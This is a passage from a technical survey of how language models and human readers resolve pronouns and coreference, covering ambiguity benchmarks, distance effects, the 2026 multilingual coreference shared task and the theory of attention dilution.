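| o3 | Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 36.0% | 84.5% |

No prompt produced high scores on both measures. With the "wait" prompt, GPT-4o noticed nearly every ambiguous sentence because it called almost everything ambiguous.

The sum of the two scores roughly measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. A model that answered "Ambiguous" equally often for both kinds could total at most 100. Across the six prompts that Shore and colleagues tried, Llama's totals ranged from 89 to 118 and GPT-4o's from 105 to 127, while o3's totals were 115 and 121. So the models distinguished the two kinds to some extent, but changing the prompt mostly changed how often they answered "Ambiguous".

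The human total is 155, but the scoring is generous to people because they could answer "probably Emily", which counted as correct for a clear sentence and as noticing ambiguity for an ambiguous one. Someone who gave a "probably" answer to both sentences about Brian would get full marks on both. With the prompts that mentioned ambiguity, the models had to choose between a name and "Ambiguous". If only "definitely" answers count, people were right on 51% of the clear sentences. Many of these sentences evidently aren't very clear, so a model that calls one ambiguous may be cautious rather than mistaken.

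GPT-4o did about as well as people on the clear sentences (80% versus 77%) when it had the same five options and "probably" counted as correct. Under the stricter count, GPT-4o and Llama both did worse on sentences about women than on sentences about men. GPT-4o scored 35% for women and 52% for men, Llama scored 29% and 48%, and people scored 49% and 53%.

A model's answer to an ambiguous item should not count as a failure of pronoun resolution, whichever person it names, because the text does not settle who is meant. The answer key records only what the test's author had in mind. If 20 out of 100 items are ambiguous and the correct answer to each is chosen at random from two people, a reader who understands everything perfectly will still score only about 90. Naming one person without expressing doubt can be a fault, for instance in a summary of a witness statement, but it should be scored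 separately.

To test the effect of distance, a researcher might lengthen the archive passage by having Marta come home and inspect the cellar before "She sealed all three sheets in plastic." Many people would then take "She" to be Marta, but a model that gave the same answer would be marked wrong under the original answer key. People therefore need to judge the longer version again before a drop in accuracy can count as an effect of distance.

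### How people handle two characters of the same gender

*Children's use of gender and order-of-mention during pronoun comprehension* (Arnold, Brown-Schmidt and Trueswell, 2007) describes an eye-tracking study from 2000 in which adults used both gender and order of mention as early as 200 milliseconds after the end of the pronoun. When both candidates are women, order of mention still favours the one mentioned first. In the paper's own experiments, children aged three to five used gender quickly but showed little or no preference for the first person mentioned.

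Brain recordings show a distinctive response, called Nref, when two or more antecedents are equally plausible, as *Beyond Gender Stereotypes in Language Comprehension* explains. *Distinct ERP signatures for singular “they” and gender violations* describes it as a sustained negative signal over the front of the head, associated with difficulty in linking a pronoun to one antecedent.

Speakers also avoid ambiguous pronouns. In a pilot experiment reported in *The effect of additional characters on choice of referring expression* (Arnold and Griffin, 2007), students continued cartoon stories about Disney characters. They referred to the main character with a pronoun 48% of the time when the other character had a different gender, and 23% of the time when the two shared a gender. When the story had only one character, they used a pronoun 85% of the time, although those stories differed in other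 ways. In a subset of 16 students, nobody used a pronoun for the second of two same-gender characters. In a controlled follow-up, adding a second character of a different gender still made speakers use fewer pronouns, even though "he" or "she" would have been clear. Arnold and Griffin attribute this to competition for the speaker's attention.

These habits make KnowRef and GAP less alike than they seem. A writer describing Warren and Rose could safely use "she" for Rose. If Warren had been Wanda, the writer might have repeated Rose's name instead. KnowRef's name swaps can therefore create sentences that people would tend to avoid, and the second person named is the right answer in about half of its examples. In GAP, writers chose their pronouns when both names were already of the same gender, so GAP is the better guide to how often such pronouns cause trouble in real text.

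### More than two candidates

None of these tests uses more than two candidates of the same gender. KnowRef and AmbiCoref have exactly two, and Porada and Cheung reduced every natural passage to two. *It Depends* (2025) uses two or three candidates, but they are things, and "it" has no gender to match. A model reads about a helicopter, an owl and a drum, for example, and then gets a question like "Why can it fly?" Only one candidate fits the question when there are two, but two fit when there are three, so the extra candidate also makes the question ambiguous.

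GAP offers some indirect evidence. Webster and colleagues ran several simple methods twice, once with every person named in the passage as a candidate and once with only the two marked names. With fewer candidates, the F1 score of the grammatical rule rose from 65.2 to 69.2, and that of a method combining attention heads from a small translation model rose from 56.2 to 62.3. The additional people could be of any gender, and the experiment did not control how many there were.

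In the same comparison, random guessing scored 43.6 on masculine pronouns and 39.3 on feminine ones with all candidates available, but 47.5 and 50.5 when choosing between only two names. Passages with feminine pronouns seem to mention more other people, which could contribute to the gender gap by lowering a system's score on them even if it treated men and women alike.

A direct test could compare "Wanda tries to apologize to Rose while Clara and Joan look on, but she refuses to accept" with a version that replaces "Clara and Joan look on" with "rain and hail beat down". The first version mentions two more women, but both have the same number of words and the same distance between "Rose" and "she".

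## Tests that move the antecedent further back

RUFF can't measure the effect of distance alone. Psychologists had found ways around this problem by the late 1970s, and a 2026 test of language models uses their stories.

### Distance and human readers

*In search of referents for nouns and pronouns* (Clark and Sengul, 1979) had 24 students read a three-sentence paragraph, then a fourth sentence, and press a button once they understood the fourth. That sentence contained a pronoun or a noun phrase such as "the chair", whose antecedent appeared once in the paragraph. The first three sentences had no natural order, so the researchers could move the antecedent by reordering them, without adding any words.

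| Position of the antecedent | Time with a pronoun | Time with a noun |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence back | 1,847 ms | 1,802 ms |
| Two sentences back | 2,133 ms | 2,166 ms |
| Three sentences back | 2,280 ms | 2,174 ms |

Nearly all of the slowdown came when the antecedent moved from one sentence back to two. The difference between two and three sentences back averaged only 77 milliseconds and was not statistically reliable. Two more experiments suggested that the boundary was the last clause, not the last sentence. Clark and Sengul concluded that readers have ready access to whatever the latest clause mentioned but have to search for anything older.

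The psychologist Edward O'Brien used longer stories in a 1987 study. *The role of causal connections in the retrieval of text* (O'Brien and Myers, 1987) describes and extends that study. In one story, Cathy decides to buy her daughter a doll, shops for her husband, and picks up a pie at a bakery on the way home. One version ends with "Her friend asked her what she had bought for her daughter", which refers to the doll, mentioned 15 sentences earlier. In the other version, the friend asks what she had bought "at the bakery", which refers to the pie, mentioned six sentences earlier.

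People read the final sentence more slowly on average when it referred to the earlier object, but this did not hold for all 16 stories. When other readers had rated the earlier object as more important, people retrieved it faster than the later one. O'Brien and Myers reanalysed the reading times and found that the number of causal links between an object and the rest of the story predicted them. The other measures they tried did not significantly improve the prediction.

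They also questioned 40 students after each story. The students took 1,937 milliseconds to name the earlier object and 1,945 to name the later one, with error rates of 7% and 6%. Neither difference was reliable. A second experiment, in which students counted backwards for eight seconds before each question, also found no effect of distance. With these stories, distance slowed reading but made no measurable difference to the answers afterwards.

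Other human results are mixed too. *Working memory, reading ability and the effects of distance and typicality* (Joseph, Bremner and colleagues, 2015) describes one experiment in which an extra sentence had no reliable effect on adults and a later eye-tracking experiment in which it did. It also describes a study of children who did better with near antecedents in one text and with far antecedents in another. In the paper's own eye-tracking study of 30 children aged 10 and 11, distance affected reading times, but the children showed no sign of resolving the hardest references (to distant, untypical antecedents) while they read. Readers can evidently move on without working out what an expression refers to, so reading time doesn't reliably show whether they have resolved it.

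### An early test with BERT

*Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models* (Pandit and Hou, 2021) tested a related ability called bridging, in which an expression depends on an earlier one without referring to the same thing. For example, a news article mentions a survey of firms and continues, "Seventeen percent reported their customers being robbed." The reader has to infer that this means seventeen percent of the firms. Pandit and Hou changed the text to "Seventeen percent of ___" and, from an average of 148 earlier mentions, took the one the model rated most probable as its answer.

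| Position of the antecedent | Accuracy of BERT-base |
|---|---|
| First sentence of the article | 38.65% |
| Same sentence as the expression | 26.92% |
| One sentence back | 20.58% |
| Two sentences back | 17.30% |
| More than two sentences back | 10.98% |

The last row is weak evidence about the effect of distance, because these antecedents were missing from BERT's input. BERT received only the first sentence of the article, the two sentences before the expression, and the expression's own sentence. Pandit and Hou give the same 10.98% for the 91 expressions whose antecedents were left out.

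The decline from 26.92% to 17.30% is better evidence, but it covers only two sentences. Even the 17.30% may depend little on the antecedent, because BERT still scored 17.20% across all the items when it was given only the expression with "of" and a blank. This is presumably because some pairs, such as "principal" and "school", go together in any text.

Pandit and Hou attribute the high score for first sentences to journalists' habit of introducing an article's main subject at the start. Similarly, O'Brien found that people could retrieve an important object quickly even when it was further away.

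Pandit and Hou also found that attention from the expression to its antecedent weakened with distance, up to the ten sentences they could fit into BERT's input. They did not test whether the weaker attention caused the errors.

### The same stories, read by language models

Zhang and colleagues tested five open models, ranging from GPT-2-XL (2019) to Mistral-24B (January 2025), on 16 stories from O'Brien. The antecedent was an average of 5.6 sentences back in the near versions and 15.2 in the far ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers to the comprehension questions.

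Near antecedents in the title were predicted to be easiest and far ones outside it hardest, with the other two versions in between. Two more experiments tested the same kind of prediction on 19 other stories, also in four versions each.

| Experiment | What varied | Models whose surprisal followed the prediction | Models whose accuracy followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentences back; title | GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B | GPT-2-XL |
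| 2 | Distance in the story's space; time passed in the story | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | GPT-2-XL |
| 3 | Typical or untypical antecedent; typical or untypical rival | None | Llama-3.1-8B |

The clearest result is for surprisal in the first experiment, where even Mistral-24B, which did not follow the full order, had higher surprisal for far antecedents than for near ones overall. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B had accuracy too high to show an effect. Zhang and colleagues treat falling accuracy as the human pattern, but the people O'Brien and Myers questioned about these stories did no worse on the earlier object, so a model whose accuracy stays level behaves much as they did.

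The surprisal result doesn't reveal how large the effect of distance was. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the four values for each story so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1:

(surprisal − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Rescaling surprisals to run from 0 to 1 stops a few stories with extreme values from dominating the average, but it makes a trivial difference look the same as a large one. For example, surprisals of 3.0, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.2 bits become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and so do surprisals of 3, 6, 6 and 9 bits.

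The wording of the stories may also be a problem. O'Brien varied the distance by changing what the final sentence referred to, so "for her daughter" appeared in the far version and "at the bakery" in the near one. If the models were tested on these same endings, part of the difference in surprisal could come from the words themselves. Agreement between the models wouldn't rule this out, since all five were tested on the same 16 stories. The design keeps story length constant, but the far antecedent is always closer to the beginning, so distance and position change together.

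Even without significance tests, we can roughly compare the results with chance. If the four versions fell in random order of difficulty, the predicted easiest and hardest would come first and last one time in twelve. Four of the five models matched this prediction, far more than chance would produce. In the second and third experiments, however, only four of the twenty comparisons did, and chance would produce one or two.

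### Distance inside the story

The second experiment kept about 15 sentences between the antecedent and the expression and varied how far apart the two were in the story. A mechanic kicks a metal chair, goes home for a tool, and later feels foolish for having kicked "the metal furniture". The trip takes ten minutes in one version and two hours in another. Other versions vary the physical distance.

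Surprisal rose with physical distance in every model except Pythia-12B. Zhang and colleagues count this as human-like, but human readers of the same stories showed an effect of elapsed time and none of physical distance (Varma and Janssen, 2019, *The structure of situation models as revealed by anaphor resolution*). The models may have responded to some difference in wording that people ignored.

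### A rival object

In the third experiment, the rival was a wooden desk or a wooden shelf. The desk should compete more strongly with the chair because it is more typical furniture than the shelf. No model's surprisal followed the predicted order. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model whose accuracy followed it, but it gave few correct answers overall.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's preference for recent text could produce distance effects, whereas interference requires similar memories to compete, and transformers have no explicit mechanism for that. Their experiment only weakly supports this explanation. The desk is wooden, so "metal" already excludes it. A desk may also make "furniture" more predictable but its antecedent harder to identify, which would push surprisal in opposite directions. Competing antecedents also seem to affect models in other tests, such as RUFF and its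 German counterpart.

"The metal furniture" and "what she had bought for her daughter" both describe what the reader should look for, but "she" indicates little beyond gender and number. A distant antecedent might therefore be much harder to recover from a pronoun, which matters for all three experiments. Clark and Sengul found that pronouns and nouns behaved alike, but they tested only people, with antecedents at most three sentences back. Writers also rarely use a pronoun for something they last mentioned 15 sentences earlier, so replacing "the metal furniture" with "it" would often produce a pronoun that people couldn't resolve either.

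### Stories with the names removed

Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, kept the distance between mentions the same but removed the information that connects distant ones. They tested whether GPT-2 needs this information to predict how long people take to read each word, using reading times from four collections of English texts.

To measure predictive power, they predicted reading times from simple properties such as word length and frequency, then added GPT-2's surprisal and measured how much the predictions improved on held-out data. They repeated this, giving GPT-2 between 1 and 1,023 preceding tokens. Predictive power often peaked slightly at two to four tokens, then dipped, and was highest overall at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens.

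To find out why distant text helped, the researchers made two altered versions of each text. In the first, pronouns replaced the people and things mentioned more than once. A passage about a buffalo hunter and a man named Blue Throat now included the sentence "Only he stayed where he was, his elbows supporting his massive frame." The sentence is fluent, but the reader can't tell who "he" is. In the second version, a control, pronouns replaced only things mentioned once. Blue Throat kept his name, but his elbows and his frame became pronouns. The two versions changed similar numbers of tokens (22,695 and 21,640). When measuring surprisal at a replaced expression, the researchers restored its original wording, so only the preceding text differed.

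With the longest context, the first alteration reduced the smallest GPT-2 model's predictive power by 16.5% to 42.4%, depending on the collection and the measure of reading time. The reduction was significantly greater than in the control for the three collections of longer texts. For Provo, whose paragraphs average only 60 tokens, it was no greater than in the control, so the 16.5%, which comes from Provo, shouldn't count as an effect of coreference. The larger figures also somewhat overstate that effect where the control lost predictive power too, because they measure the loss relative to the unaltered text rather than the control.

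These results suggest that GPT-2 uses earlier mentions of people and things when it predicts later words, sometimes over hundreds of tokens. They don't show how often it identifies the right antecedent, because a model could resolve pronouns badly and still predict reading times well. The alteration also removes repeated words. If "Blue Throat" no longer appears earlier in the text, a model that merely predicts that names will recur will give the name a lower probability, even if it doesn't keep track of the man. The control can't rule this out, because the things it replaces were never repeated.

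Pronouns also benefited little from the longer context. When Kajikawa and colleagues compared a two-token context with the longest one, predictive power improved significantly for nouns, numerals, verbs, auxiliaries and prepositions, but not for pronouns.

Their only accuracy figures come from a check of whether the altered texts still made sense. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, answered 60 two-choice questions about ten texts averaging 1,237 tokens. It got all 60 right with the original texts, 55 when pronouns had replaced the recurring people and things, and 54 with the control. Many questions were about details, such as where a huntsman put a boar's tongue, and a model can often answer these without keeping the characters apart.

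## Coreference in novels and other long documents

Most of the tests so far use texts that fit on a page. Novels have more characters and longer gaps between their appearances, but few researchers have annotated whole ones because the work is slow. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (Bourgois and Poibeau, 2025) annotated the characters in three French novels. Each 100,000 tokens took about 40 hours, even though a program had already marked most of the mentions.

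### Long ranges, short distances

In these novels, the average range of an entity was 17,529 tokens. The longest was 115,369 tokens, almost the full length of the longest novel. Yet 95% of pronouns had an antecedent within the seven preceding mentions, slightly closer than in LitBank. For names and noun phrases, 95% had an antecedent within 270 mentions, and the largest 1% of gaps were over 1,700 mentions.

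A main character's mentions can span a whole novel, but most of them come soon after the previous one. If a character appears in chapter 2 and returns only in chapter 30, the first and last mentions are also far apart, but much of that distance is a single gap.

Corpus statistics can blur the difference between range and distance. *NovelCR* (Tong and Wang, 2025) presents a collection of annotated English and Chinese novels in which 85% of the English coreference pairs and 83% of the Chinese ones span three or more sentences. Whether this means that most antecedents are far away depends on which pairs Tong and Wang counted. Suppose a text mentions Marta once in each of ten consecutive sentences. Every mention after the first has an antecedent one sentence back, yet 36 of the 45 possible pairs (80%) span at least three sentences. If the NovelCR figures cover all pairs, they mostly reflect range.

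Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues (2025), in *BookCoref*, avoided most of the manual work by building a program that annotates the characters in whole books. They also provide two fully annotated English novels for testing, which average 97,140 tokens. They report that current systems perform worse on books than on shorter documents. The way CoNLL F1 works suggests an explanation for this other than distant pronouns.

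### How one lost link splits a character

Suppose a novel has a single character with 1,000 mentions. A system links them all correctly until halfway through, where it fails to recognise the character and starts a new entity, leaving two entities with 500 mentions each. MUC, which counts links, is still 99.9, but B³ falls to 66.7 and CEAF-e to 44.4, so CoNLL F1 is only 70.4. This one missed link lowers CoNLL F1 by about 30 points, whereas one misattributed pronoun would barely change it.

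Bourgois and Poibeau's results fit this pattern. They gave their system the correct mentions and asked it only to group them.

| Texts | MUC | B³ | CEAF-e | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French test texts of 2,000 tokens | 92.43 | 70.67 | 75.59 | 79.56 |
| Three whole novels, 93,019 tokens on average | 96.64 | 52.36 | 46.45 | 65.15 |

The link score was higher on whole novels, but the other two scores were much lower. The system was evidently linking most mentions to the right neighbours but splitting one character's mentions into several groups or merging different characters. The 14-point fall in CoNLL F1 is therefore poor evidence that it resolved individual pronouns less accurately in longer texts. Human annotators also disagree on some groupings. Two who annotated the same 5,000-token samples from each novel had an agreement of 86.36 CoNLL F1.

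The errors also give some indication of whether distance or competition is the bigger problem. The system considers the 30 preceding mentions for each pronoun and the preceding 300 for each name or noun phrase. Across the three novels and 28 shorter French texts, it chose wrongly for 8,496 mentions, or 12%. In 1,478 of these errors, the right antecedent lay beyond the search limit. In the other 7,018 (83%), it was among the candidates, and the system nearly always picked a wrong mention rather than none. Some of those antecedents may still have been quite far back, and the count includes names and nouns as well as pronouns. The system is also a small specialised network, so a large language model might make different mistakes.

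Bourgois and Poibeau recovered part of the loss by linking names across the whole book. If the system consistently linked "Sir Ralph Brown" and "Raphael" when they occurred near each other, a program linked them throughout the book. It also used pairs that clearly referred to different people, as in "Ralph and Mr. Delmare", to prevent false mergers. In texts of more than 20,000 tokens, the method raised B³ by 5 to 10 points while MUC stayed about the same.

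Faulty groups can cause errors in tasks that rely on them. Bourgois and Poibeau used their groups to infer gender, assigning every mention the majority gender of its group. This method found 93% of the mentions of female characters, compared with 47% from names and grammatical clues alone. But the share of "female" labels that were correct fell from 99% to 90%, because some groups mixed men and women.

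### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The broadest comparison of coreference systems comes from a yearly competition. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík et al., 2025) describes the first edition with a separate track for language models. That edition compared nine systems on 22 datasets in 17 languages. The best language model scored 62.96, almost 13 points behind the overall winner, a specialised system called CorPipe.

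The 2026 edition focused on long-range entities. It had ten systems and 27 datasets in 19 languages, including new collections of long French and Dutch literary texts and English fantasy stories. Novák and colleagues ranked the systems by average CoNLL F1. The table gives the main results.

| System | Type | Average CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipe, seven models combined | Specialised, encoder-based | 77.11 |
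| CorPipe, largest single model | Specialised, encoder-based | 76.18 |
| LLM-LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 74.32 |
| LLM-UWB | Mainly Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 73.83 |
| LLM-PortNLP | Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 68.69 |
| Stanza | Specialised, encoder-based | 67.00 |
| Organisers' baseline | Specialised, encoder-based | 54.54 |
| LLM-Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with examples | 46.19 |

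Fine-tuned language models had nearly caught up with CorPipe, through better ways of marking mentions as well as better understanding of the texts. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau, 2026) describes how one such system, LLM-LatticeNLP, was built. In tests on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, changing how the model marked and numbered mentions raised its score from 48.22 to 54.40. The largest single gain came from tagging only the main word of each mention, while one wordier set of tags lowered the score by almost 3 points.

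Further training on each dataset separately brought the small model to 61.37. This helped because annotators follow different rules, so a model can resolve references correctly and still lose points for marking different mentions than the annotators did. Two French collections of similar texts have 13.6 and 27.9 annotated mentions per 100 tokens, because the first covers only certain types of entity. A model trained on all the datasets together marked 64% too many mentions in the first and 28% too few in the second.

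Claude Haiku 4.5 received no training on the datasets, only detailed instructions and usually three examples of up to 500 words. Novák and colleagues conclude that this was not enough to beat even the baseline. However, much of the trouble was in finding mentions, which a system must do before it can link them. Haiku found 54% of the annotated mentions on average, against 68% for the baseline.

Eleven datasets also test pronouns that the writer left out. In the Spanish for "the driver saw the car and tried to brake", the verb for "tried" has no written subject, so the system has to insert a marker for the missing subject and link it to the driver. Haiku did especially badly on these datasets, averaging 40.1 compared with 54.5 for the baseline. The gap was much smaller on the other sixteen, where Haiku averaged 50.4 and the baseline 54.5.

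Haiku is also a poor guide to what prompting can achieve, since it is Anthropic's smallest model. In 2025, a prompted language model beat CorPipe by 10.4 points on the Ancient Hebrew dataset. The language models in the 2026 competition were all released before 2026, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

### What happens on the longest-range documents

To study long-range entities, Novák and colleagues sorted documents by the range that 95% of each document's entities stay within. They then averaged CoNLL F1 over successive groups of documents with similar ranges.

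LLM-UWB did slightly better than LLM-LatticeNLP on documents with medium ranges, and the two were level between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. On the longest-range documents, LLM-LatticeNLP kept its score and beat every other system, while LLM-UWB's score fell by roughly 15 points. CorPipe also held up well.

These scores cover every entity in a document, including the many with short ranges. The organisers tried to score long entities alone but could not find a fair way to do it. Suppose they counted only entities with a range of at least 2,000 words, and a system missed only the last mention of a character whose true range was 2,010 words. The system's predicted range might then be 1,950 words, and it would get no credit for the character.

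They also sorted the documents by the longest gap between neighbouring mentions of the same entity. The graph looked very similar because documents with long ranges tend to have long gaps too, so neither ordering can separate an effect of range from an effect of gap length.

### Two windows, joined differently

LLM-UWB can take in 55,000 tokens at once, but it did not read the longest documents in one pass. To reduce computation, its developers used an overlapping scrolling window on four datasets, including the three with the longest ranges. LLM-LatticeNLP uses only 3,072 tokens of earlier text. Comparing the two systems therefore does not show that a model does worse when it has more text to attend to. The table covers the six datasets that the organisers class as long-range.

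| Dataset | 95% of entity ranges are within | How LLM-UWB read it | LLM-UWB | LLM-LatticeNLP | CorPipe, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French LitBankFr | 11,583 words | Scrolling window | 60.5 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Dutch OpenBoek | 8,708 words | Scrolling window | 66.1 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| French Democrat | 7,440 words | Scrolling window | 66.7 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| English FantasyCoref | 2,087 words | One pass | 80.2 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
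| French ANCOR | 2,073 words | One pass | 77.5 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| English LitBank | 1,939 words | One pass | 84.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

LLM-UWB scored within 1.4 points of the other system on datasets where it read documents in one pass. It was 8 to 20 points behind on three of the four datasets where it used a scrolling window. The fourth was Latin, where ranges are very short, and the gap was only 2.5 points. This pattern suggests that LLM-UWB had trouble carrying entities from one window to the next, although the Latin data had a conversion fault and may not be reliable. The three datasets with large gaps also contain the longest documents, so LLM-UWB might have scored poorly on them in one pass too, but nobody has reported that comparison.

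LLM-LatticeNLP annotates six sentences at a time. Its input also includes the preceding text with the tags it has already added, such as tags marking "Ines" and an earlier "she" as entity 4. Before each step, a program renumbers the entities in this window from zero. The model reuses these numbers for people already in the window and gives new people the next free numbers. The program then converts the numbers back to those used for the whole document. A character can therefore keep the same identity through an entire novel, as long as each new mention is close enough to the last for both to fit in the window.

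For 99.84% of mentions, the nearest antecedent lies within the 3,072-token window. The design does not handle the other 0.16%, which are the truly distant cases. If a character has been absent for longer than the window, the character's old number is no longer in the model's input, so the model has to treat the character as new.

CorPipe has a similar limit. It processes one sentence at a time, with as much preceding text as fits into 2,560 tokens, and links each mention to its most likely antecedent within that window (Straka, 2026, *CorPipe at CRAC 2026*). The two systems that coped best with long ranges both used short windows. This worked because most long ranges consist of short links, so the results don't show that either system can find a distant antecedent.

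LLM-LatticeNLP had the highest score on the Dutch novels, even though it evidently split many long-range characters into several shorter-range entities. In its output, 95% of entities had a range of 502 words or less, compared with 4,183 words or less in the correct annotation.

LLM-UWB made a different mistake in the French novels. It produced only 341 entities with a single mention, while the annotators had 843, and its entities tended to have longer ranges than the annotated ones. This could be a numbering problem that Bourgois and colleagues describe in earlier systems. If an old character's number is no longer visible, the model may give the same number to a new character, which merges the two. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLM-UWB's ranges were far too short in the Dutch novels.

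### Scores for pronouns alone

None of the averages so far shows how often a system resolved a pronoun correctly. Novák and colleagues provide two breakdowns by word type, but neither gives that figure.

| What they scored | System | Pronouns | Common nouns | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities with at least one mention of this type | CorPipe, combined | 78.1 | 73.7 | 79.2 |
| Entities with at least one mention of this type | LLM-LatticeNLP | 71.9 | 71.2 | 76.6 |
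| Mentions of this type only | CorPipe, combined | 70.1 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Mentions of this type only | LLM-LatticeNLP | 63.7 | 61.9 | 62.3 |

In the upper half of the table, the pronoun column covers every entity that has a pronoun, including its names and nouns, so errors on names lower the "pronoun" score. In the lower half, the organisers removed everything except the pronouns, leaving only the links between pronouns. A system that swapped two heroines' names throughout a novel but kept their pronouns in separate groups would get a perfect pronoun score in this half.

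The comparison between the two systems is also uneven. The language models left the word type blank for the omitted pronouns they inserted, while most omitted pronouns in the answer key are labeled "pronoun". The filter therefore removed many of the models' answers but kept the corresponding items in the answer key. This could account for some of LLM-LatticeNLP's 6-point deficit.

The separate scores for omitted pronouns measure pronoun resolution more directly, because they count each pronoun individually. The combined CorPipe system had F1 scores from 72 (on one of the two Hungarian datasets) to 93 (Spanish), and LLM-LatticeNLP ranged from 70 to 90. Inserting a pronoun in the wrong place or failing to insert it also counts as an error. Novák and colleagues don't divide these results by distance or by the number of candidates, so the results can't show whether either made the task harder.

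### A long-context test with a misleading name

Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) tests how well language models use long inputs. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, such as three requests for a poem about rain, with many other requests in between. At the end, the user asks the model to reproduce one of the replies, for example the second poem about rain. Despite its name, the test doesn't require the model to say what a pronoun refers to.

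"The second poem about rain" refers to an earlier poem by both subject and position, so the model can distinguish it from the two similar poems by finding all three, putting them in order and copying the one requested. To resolve "she" in the archive passage, the model has to work out which woman could have sealed the sheets, which it can't do by counting or copying.

A low MRCR score could mean that a model confuses similar passages, loses count or copies inaccurately. We could not conclude from it that the model also misreads pronouns, most of which have an antecedent a few mentions back. A model with a perfect score could still wrongly take "she" to refer to Marta.

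Question-answering tests on whole novels have a similar limitation. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses English novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens. A model that answers a plot question correctly may have relied on passages that use the characters' names.

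## The theory of attention dilution and position effects

Long-input tests rarely involve pronouns, but they have produced explanations that should apply whenever a model has to use something from earlier in a text. In attention dilution, a relevant token's share of attention falls as a fixed total is divided among more tokens. A position effect is a change in accuracy that depends on where the needed information appears in the input. All the experiments in this section use tasks without pronouns, such as answering factual questions or solving maths problems, so they can show how long inputs affect a model but not how often it will choose the wrong antecedent for a pronoun.

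### How extra tokens dilute attention

At each position, an attention head gives every available token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

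Suppose that at "She" a head scores "Ines" 5 units above every other token. We can set the other scores to 0, so each of those tokens adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, while "Ines" adds exp(5), or about 148.4. Among n tokens, the share of "Ines" is

148.4 / (148.4 + n − 1)

| Tokens | Share of "Ines" with a margin of 5 | Margin needed for a share of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
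| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

The last column comes from replacing 5 with an unknown margin and solving for it. To hold a share p, the head needs a margin of

ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

The second term doesn't depend on length, so the margin has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ten times as much text raises the required margin by about 2.3, and a million tokens would require a margin of 14.2. *Sessa* (2026) proves a related result without assuming that the other tokens have equal scores. If the top token leads the runner-up by at least ln((n − 1)/ε), its share is at least 1 − ε.

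### Filler and rivals

Each filler token gets very little attention, so filler takes much attention from the antecedent only when there is a lot of it. Even one rival can take a large share if it scores almost as high as the antecedent. If the antecedent "Ines" scores 1 unit above each of k rivals, and everything else scores too low to matter, "Ines" gets e / (e + k) of the attention. That is 0.73 with one rival and 0.40 with four, however short the text is.

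Most texts contain both. In the next table, "Ines" scores 5 units above the filler and each rival scores 4 units above it.

| Tokens | Share of "Ines" with one rival | With four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

In all four cells, "Ines" gets 2.7 times as much attention as any single rival. Filler reduces attention to the correct antecedent and its rivals by the same proportion, so it weakens the evidence without favouring any candidate. Dilution alone should therefore push a model towards the answer it would give without the context, rather than towards a rival.

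RUFF items are too short for much dilution. In the accountant item, 18 words come before the blank without a distractor and 29 with one. If we treat words as tokens and keep the margin of 5, 11 extra words of filler would lower the share of the accountant's "her" from 0.90 to 0.84. If one of those words were the taxpayer's "their", scoring only 1 unit below "her", the share would fall to 0.65. These scores are invented, but they suggest that the rival pronoun did more than the added length to cause the 34-point fall in accuracy.

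Researchers can also test the two causes by varying length and the number of rival antecedents separately. If dilution is the problem, adding a thousand words about the weather should lower accuracy, and replacing a few of those words with the names of other women should make little further difference. If rival antecedents are the problem, the text about the weather should have little effect, but accuracy should fall when the names are added.

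### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dilution is unavoidable when a head's scores all lie within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest scores are at most s units apart, each token's share of attention among n tokens lies between exp(−s)/n and exp(s)/n. Both limits shrink towards zero as n grows.

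The theorem extends this to whole transformers. The scores stay within a fixed range no matter how long the input is, because the vocabulary is finite, the layers are continuous functions, and softmax attention only averages its inputs. So for any share of attention above zero, there is an input length beyond which every token in every head receives less than that share.

The proof assumes that heads attend to the whole input and that the temperature, which divides the scores before softmax, is above zero. At zero, all the attention would go to the highest-scoring token. The theorem doesn't apply to some position encodings, which subtract a penalty that keeps growing with distance, so the scores have no lower limit. But this prevents dilution only for nearby tokens, so it doesn't help when the antecedent is far away.

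The theorem doesn't specify the length at which dilution becomes harmful. To estimate that length, we need the spread of scores in actual models. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of computer code, the spread averaged 5.7 units across heads. At that length, a head with the average spread could give any one token at most about 7% of its attention. The widest spread was 14.8 units. A head that kept this spread could in principle give one token half its attention in a text of more than two million tokens. The theorem applies to both heads, but dilution may not matter for the second in any novel-length text.

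Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set. The network was trained on sets of up to 16 items and was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16. Its accuracy fell to 81.3% with 256 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

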